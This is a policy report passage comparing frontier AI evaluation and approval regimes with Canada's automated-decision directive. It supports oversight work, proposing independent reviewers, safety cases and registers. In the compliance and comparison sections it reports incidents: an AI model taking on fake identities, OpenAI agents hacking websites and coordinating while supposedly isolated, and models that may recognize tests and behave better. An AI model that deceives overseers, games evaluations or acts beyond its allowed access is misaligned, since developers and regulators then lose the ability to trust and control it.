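CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a task force, overseen by CAISI, that looks for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Leading US companies agreed to submit models before release. The government didn't disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do after a bad result.

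A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a second arrangement, limited to cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

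An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a voluntary review period of 90 days. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* says the White House withdrew it after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected. It also says that part of the evaluation will take place out of public view. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a detailed description of a cyberattack test could help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a model passed, or whether the government tested it at all.

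Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5, so developers have good reason to treat the voluntary process as not fully voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) even write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers, before and after release. It is a research body within a government department, not a regulator, and can't order a company to hold back a model. It publishes some of its findings. In one report this year, it described an Anthropic model that had taken on several fake identities.

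### Proposals in the United States

Three serious proposals for federal legislation were under consideration in early December 2026. As Hashim and colleagues explain in their comparison, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

**The MONITOR Act** is the only one of the three that would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would examine the models. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

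The FRONTIER Act would let the government object to a model's release, but developers wouldn't need its permission. The first version, from July, required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A new under secretary of commerce would license the outside verifiers and have 180 days to write the main rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The FAI, a think tank that praised the July bill, noted that the bill would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, released in November, makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

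The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also rely on a power to object, but government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, argued that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months.

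The choice between approval and objection matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A backlog would hold up safe and dangerous models alike under MONITOR, which requires approval, while the other two bills would let both through unless the regulator objected in time. Developers would therefore bear the consequences of delay under MONITOR, and the public would bear them under the other two bills.

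None of these proposals will become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, as AIDA did in Canada. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The next Congress may therefore be more receptive, but Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

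### The rules compared

The table compares the regimes on the questions that earlier sections covered for Canada's directive. A dash marks a point left out of the comparison.

| Regime and status | What triggers assessment | Who assesses | Who reviews | What the public can read | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Training compute, or a Commission decision | Developer | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed | Commission can restrict or recall a model; no approval needed |
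| California SB 53 (in force) | Release of a new frontier model | Developer | No required outside reviewer | Safety framework and report on each model | Nobody under this law |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Developer | No required outside reviewer | Similar to California | Nobody under this law |
| US testing by agreement (in operation) | Developer's agreement; for the June order, cyber capability | CAISI and security agencies | Same agencies | No required publication | Nobody under the agreements, but the government has used export controls |
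| UK AI Security Institute (in operation) | Developer's agreement | Institute | Institute | Some findings | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Developer's size and computing power | Developer | Licensed outside verifiers | Safety framework | Government could object |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Plan to release an advanced model | Independent verifiers | Government | — | Government, by refusing approval |
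| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Government evaluators | Commerce Department | More disclosure, with details still in draft | Commerce Secretary could object |

Under the laws in force, developers assess their own models, much as Canadian departments assess their own systems. The EU can withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than any in the directive, but California's law has no equivalent. The state laws cover developers based on company size and computing power. Neither directly measures danger, so a smaller company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power could escape most of the duties.

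### Evidence of compliance

Developers sometimes published system cards late or not at all, even when they had promised to be open. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. All three releases came before SB 53 took effect. Under that law, a large developer that did the same with a frontier model in California today could face a penalty.

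The more serious evidence from 2026 is about incidents. In May, OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and used it to post messages to each other. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), the public didn't learn of it until September, when Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". That month, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The coalition's members campaign for binding rules, so they aren't neutral, but the German case supports their claim.

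OpenAI's silence may not have broken any state's reporting rule. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, the states' definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. If agents took over a website without hurting anyone, the incident might fit neither description. A company could then comply with the law without reporting an event that regulators would want to know about.

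*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) summarizes California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November after several alleged cyberattacks by the company's models and agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the danger arose during development and testing, and an assessment finished just before release would have come too late. SB 53 only partly addresses this, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

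On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord had no deadlines until some were added in early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to complete a review by an independent board committee by then. It will be easy to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

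## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Canada's directive covers software that a government uses itself, for decisions it can describe in advance. An assessment of frontier AI involves a private company, a general-purpose model and customers whose plans nobody knows yet. Some of the problems with the directive would appear wherever an organization assesses its own system, while others come from the narrow kind of software the directive covers.

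### Where the comparison breaks down

A department controls how its system is used and can switch it off, whereas a frontier developer sells access to businesses that build their own products on the model. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), a consultation paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, points out that several organizations may contribute to one AI product, each knowing little about what the others did. So a question such as how long a decision's effects could last has no single answer for a frontier model.

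*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that most standards for managing AI risk also date from the time of narrow systems. An assessment normally starts with the system's intended use. For a frontier model, it must also cover foreseeable misuse, but methods for predicting misuse are immature and most organizations don't list possible misuses systematically. The students who tried the Canadian form and two others on a general-purpose product had a similar problem, and Johnson and Heidari concluded that such products may need their own form.

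The harms differ too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) contrasts the common, concrete harms of decision systems, such as wrongful denials, with frontier risks that were "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic. Some frontier risks are no longer speculative. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a large hack of Hugging Face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). But the worst harms, such as a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause, are still rare or have never happened, so assessors can't study them by sampling past cases, as a department can when it checks a sample of 10,000 visa decisions for mistakes.

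The directive exempts systems that are still in testing, because a trial on sample data affects nobody. A frontier model can do damage before its release, as California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies also use new models internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine internal use and the company's safety practices as well as the products it sells.

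Test results are also weaker evidence for a frontier model than for a decision tree. A decision tree processes a test file exactly as it processes a real one. A frontier model might recognize a test and behave better than usual, and the California committee's paper mentions evidence of deceptive behaviour in some models. Even without deception, a model could behave worse after release than it did in any test.

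These differences are good reasons not to copy the questionnaire. They matter less for rules about who decides, who checks and what the public can see, because a developer, like a department, is assessing a system it wants to use.

### A trigger that outsiders can check

Canadian departments decide for themselves whether the directive covers a system, and they don't have to publish their reasons when they decide it doesn't. For frontier AI, the duty to assess should depend on something a regulator can verify, such as the computing power used in training.

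The easiest facts to verify may be poor indicators of danger. Brundage and colleagues describe how early rules concentrated on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Since then, later training by trial and reward has become more important, and so has the computing power a model uses while answering. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a pre-training threshold. A small model trained on biological data might also be dangerous even if it does badly on general tests.

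Requiring an assessment when a model meets any one of several triggers would deal with much of this. The triggers could be its computing power, its general ability or a worrying result in one field. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, and also mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions to developers whose models pose little risk. A capability trigger is slightly circular, since somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing, but a cheap screening test could come first.

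Exemptions and screening tests reintroduce judgment. That is acceptable if the regulator makes the judgment, because the problem in Canada was that the department made it alone. The trigger should also apply before a company lets a model work on real systems internally. The directive offers a rough precedent, since it treats even a small pilot as live use if the pilot affects real clients.

### Separate limits for severe risks

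The Canadian questionnaire adds up points from unrelated areas, so a system with the worst possible effects can still be rated level II. The same method would work even worse for a frontier model, which developers test for many different dangers.

Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 10 in ten areas of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, then adds up the scores and applies Canada's percentage bands to the total. Model A could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, so it gets 10 in that area, but only 2 in each of the others. Model B gets 6 in every area. The regulator then tries another method and sets a limit of 8 in each area. If a model reaches a limit, its developer must deal with that risk before releasing it.

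| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | 6 |
| Each of the other nine areas | 2 | 6 |
| Total out of 100 | 28 | 60 |
| Level from the total | II (moderate) | III (high) |
| Areas at or above the limit of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Result with separate limits | No release until the developer deals with the biological risk | No limit reached |

Model A's total is lower than Model B's, although Model A could contribute to mass deaths. A deduction like Canada's 15% would reduce Model A's total to 23.8 and put the model at level I, where the directive doesn't require an outside reviewer.

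A longer form would make the problem worse. If the regulator added ten more areas and Model A scored 2 in each, its total would be 48 out of 200, or 24%. Model A would drop from level II to level I even though the assessment was more thorough.

Giving the dangerous areas more weight doesn't solve the problem either. Biology and cyberattacks would each need about 51% of all the points for a top score in that area to guarantee level III by itself, and two areas can't both have more than half.

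Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a single capability determining how a model was released. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and described it as better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. By May the company had limited its release. Canada could learn from developers' safety policies, which already set a threshold for each danger, although developers choose and apply those thresholds themselves.

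Separate limits can miss combinations of risks. A model might be fairly good at hacking, at deceiving people and at working for days without supervision, yet not reach the limit in any of these areas. A model that scored 7 out of 10 in every area would cross no limit, but its total would be 70%, near the top of level III. The regulator could use both methods, letting the limits set a minimum level that the total could raise but not lower, so that mild answers would never cancel out a severe one.

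Someone still has to decide where to set each limit. The Australian legal researchers Fraser, McIlroy and Luck, who studied the directive as a possible blueprint for AI "guardrails", call it a solid starting point in a summary from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, but say that deciding which risks are acceptable is "incredibly challenging". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) ran into this problem when people disagreed about its proposed list of banned uses, which would have been a fixed limit that no score could override. The list could have covered uses outside administrative decisions, according to TBS's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*.

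### Caution when nobody knows

A Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a risk question usually has to choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing can lead to fewer safeguards. A frontier developer should do the opposite. If it can't tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it should apply the safeguards it would use for a model that could.

Taken to the extreme, this rule would stop almost every release, because tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* recommends slowing AI development or pausing adoption until there is "conclusive evidence" that systems are safe and effective in a given context. No developer could provide such evidence for every use of a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants the most advanced systems to require licences and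 developers to have to prove that a system is suitable for release. That is more workable, but it doesn't settle how much proof is enough.

A safety case is one way to make the question manageable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the board or regulator uses it to decide. The method is common in nuclear power and aviation.

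A developer might argue that a model poses little biological risk because novices using it did no better on a laboratory planning task than novices using a search engine, and because skilled testers failed to get around its safeguards. A reviewer could challenge either claim, for example by asking whether the novices had enough time to learn to use the model. If the developer hadn't run one of the tests, the reviewer could see that the evidence was missing.

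*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) outlines feedback to TBS on the directive and the Policy on Service and Digital from AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety. The group calls for mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning for advanced AI in federal institutions. It wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation because it thinks these systems could cause very serious harm.

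That standard would be excessive for most of the systems departments have assessed so far. A tool that sorts applications for help with student loans doesn't need as much documentation as a nuclear reactor. But the proposal concerns advanced systems, and a department that let an AI agent approve and pay benefits by itself would have much more to explain. The AIA wouldn't require that explanation, because it has no question that makes the department argue that its system is safe enough. TBS could ask for a safety case at level IV, and for any general-purpose agent that can act without an officer's approval.

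Safety cases have weaknesses too. The developer chooses the evidence, and a well-written argument can hide a weak step. Nuclear engineers can also draw on decades of operating experience, which frontier developers lack. Treating unknowns cautiously therefore makes most sense where a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm. For milder risks, a developer could release the model to a small group, watch what happens and correct mistakes.

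### Reviewers the developer doesn't choose

Canadian departments choose their own peer reviewers and pay any fee. Under most current arrangements for outside testing, AI developers also choose their own testers. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which each plant hired and paid. To prevent abuse, the state already required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

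Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports. They worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, 233 of which they randomly assigned to a new system. It had four parts:

- each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random
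- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

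Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. A frontier review is certainly harder to check than a pollution audit, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney against a legal limit, while two honest experts could disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters often. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water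 or power of almost 10% of plants for some time, which gave plants a good reason to respond to truthful audits.

Reviewers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialized organizations. A random draw from such a small group could send a cybersecurity expert to review a biology test. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a separate list for each field and choosing from experts with no recent ties to the company.

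The money could come from a levy on developers, one of several options that Brundage and colleagues mention without endorsing any. They also describe how the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about US$25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor that earns that much from one client has a strong reason not to upset it.

An independent reviewer also needs enough access to the model. Most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, often for a few days or weeks. If the developer decides what the reviewer sees, changing who chooses the reviewer won't help much. The case for choosing and paying reviewers independently is still strong, and the federal government could try it with its own peer reviews before any frontier AI law exists.

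### Publication before release and a list of what is due

Canadian departments must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching an automated decision system, but the public has no list of the systems that need one, so outsiders can't tell how many assessments are missing. A frontier AI regulator could avoid this gap by publishing a register of the models that need an assessment, with the date each assessment is due and the date it arrived.

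Developers have two reasonable objections to a public register. Detailed results could help attackers or competitors, and an entry for an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. The second is easy to address because the entry could use a code name until release. Readers could notice that an assessment was late even if the register contained very little information.

The content of the assessment is harder to publish. A developer can release a shortened version, but readers then have to trust its reasons for removing material. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reduced this problem for one AI company's safety document by reading the full version, which let it say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

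Publishing everything wouldn't necessarily help. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that too much information can make a system harder to understand, and that organizations sometimes use this to hide things. Readers could miss an important failed test in a 300-page system card. It would be more useful to start the card with a short standard summary that gives the result for each severe risk and notes what the reviewer could check.

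Cobbe and colleagues also argue that accountability requires someone who can question the organization and impose consequences. Canadian visa applicants could read an AIA but couldn't do much with it. Frontier assessments would have a more expert audience, including rival developers, security researchers and regulators, so publishing them might achieve more. The effect would still depend on whether one of those readers could make the company respond.

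### New assessments when the model or its use changes

Under the directive, a significant modification requires a new AIA, but the department decides what is significant, and routine retraining doesn't usually count. Frontier models change much faster. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate finding could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

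For example, a reviewer might conclude that a model is safe to release as a chatbot that can't browse the web or run programs. If the company later let it do both, that conclusion would no longer apply, even if the model hadn't changed. The rule could list such changes in advance: new tools, a large gain on a dangerous-capability test, weaker safeguards or a new group of users.

Reviewing every update in full would be a mistake, because it would delay security fixes and leave reviewers no time for the changes that matter. Canada made a similar mistake with the directive itself when it planned to review the text every six months and couldn't keep up. Brundage and colleagues propose automated checks for frequent small changes, special reviews after major releases or incidents, and occasional deep reviews of how the company is run.

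Poor results after launch should also trigger a new assessment, because the first one can be wrong even if the system hasn't changed. In 2022 Toronto used software to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer said it was 90% accurate, but its wrong predictions kept beaches open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. City officials never overrode the tool, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever results fell well below what was promised would have caught this problem, provided somebody was measuring the results.

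### Power and staff to refuse

TBS had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by its third review, and at level II the official who wants a system can also approve it. Frontier developers have a similar approval arrangement. Amazon's safety framework, for instance, gives senior leadership the final decision on whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company a score of 10% on whether it had designated people who could advise and challenge management on risk.

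An outside body should probably be able to block a release, but the legal power to do so isn't enough, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the aircraft before it could carry passengers. Over the years, it had handed more and more of this work to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96% of the parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

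Governments may struggle to do better with AI. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most could hire and keep enough experts at public salaries, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample. By their figures, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can build this capacity if it is willing to pay. A regulator could also leave most of the testing to auditors, as long as it had enough experts to recognize a bad audit.

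A government could misuse the power too. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic complained that it had received no specific explanation. A frontier AI law should therefore require the regulator to give reasons, at least in private, and should let the developer appeal quickly to a court.

A regulator may have the power to restrict a system but not use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has one indicator for approval or filing rules and another for whether an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024. If a regulator never refuses anything, the companies it oversees may be excellent, or it may be approving whatever it receives. An occasional outside check of its approvals would help show which is true.

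### Duties in the statute, tests in the rules

The government can update the directive, but also weaken it, without a vote in Parliament. The original AIDA bill left its most important definition to future regulations. A law on frontier AI could avoid both problems by setting out the main duties in the law itself and leaving the tests to rules that a regulator can change.

The statute would require developers to assess certain models before using or releasing them. It would also specify who reviews the assessment, what developers must publish, who can stop a release and what the penalties are. The rules would contain the computing thresholds, the list of tests and the format of the report. If researchers found a better test for cyber risk, the regulator could adopt it within weeks.

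Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that it should be raised to the level of an act. She also wanted its requirements to match those of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and a further policy for AI that isn't used for automated decisions.

The line between a duty and a detail is hard to draw. A regulator that raised a technical-looking threshold tenfold could exempt nearly every developer. Legislators could let the regulator tighten a threshold on its own but require a vote, or at least a public explanation, before it loosened one. Passing the statute is also difficult, as the end of AIDA showed, and a government that waits for a perfect one may get nothing. For private developers, the alternative to a statute is mostly voluntary promises.

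### Paperwork, delay and the case for waiting

Some critics would prefer no mandatory assessments. The International Center for Law & Economics' *OSTP AI Comments 2025* (2025) recommends applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while governments collect evidence. The group sees an "option value" in waiting for better information because AI's future is very uncertain and a costly rule may be hard to undo.

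This is a good argument for most uses of AI. If a shopping assistant recommends the wrong shoes, the customer can return them, the company can fix the software and regulators can learn from the complaints. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the information would arrive too late. Existing laws also mostly apply after the damage is done. Drug regulation shows the danger of waiting, since the United States did not require approval before sale until a medicine called sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

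There is more evidence for the objection that assessments become paperwork. US inspectors who check financial auditors' work have repeatedly complained of box-checking that could miss serious problems. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the old pollution audits so unreliable that it hardly read them, and companies asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them. Yet the same kind of audit became useful once the auditors had a reason to tell the truth, which suggests that governments can fix at least some empty assessments without abolishing them.

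Delay does harm too. A capable model might help scientists find a treatment or engineers fix a dangerous security flaw, and people lose those benefits while it waits for approval. A long review would also be harder for a small developer to afford than for Google. Regulation can help an industry, though. Aviation leaders supported federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought passengers wouldn't trust aircraft without them.

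Governments can limit the delay caused by pre-release reviews by reserving full reviews for models that reach a severe-risk threshold and by giving the regulator a deadline. If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer could release the model to vetted users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, while the review continued. Hospitals and security teams could then start using the model without everyone else getting access to its most dangerous abilities.
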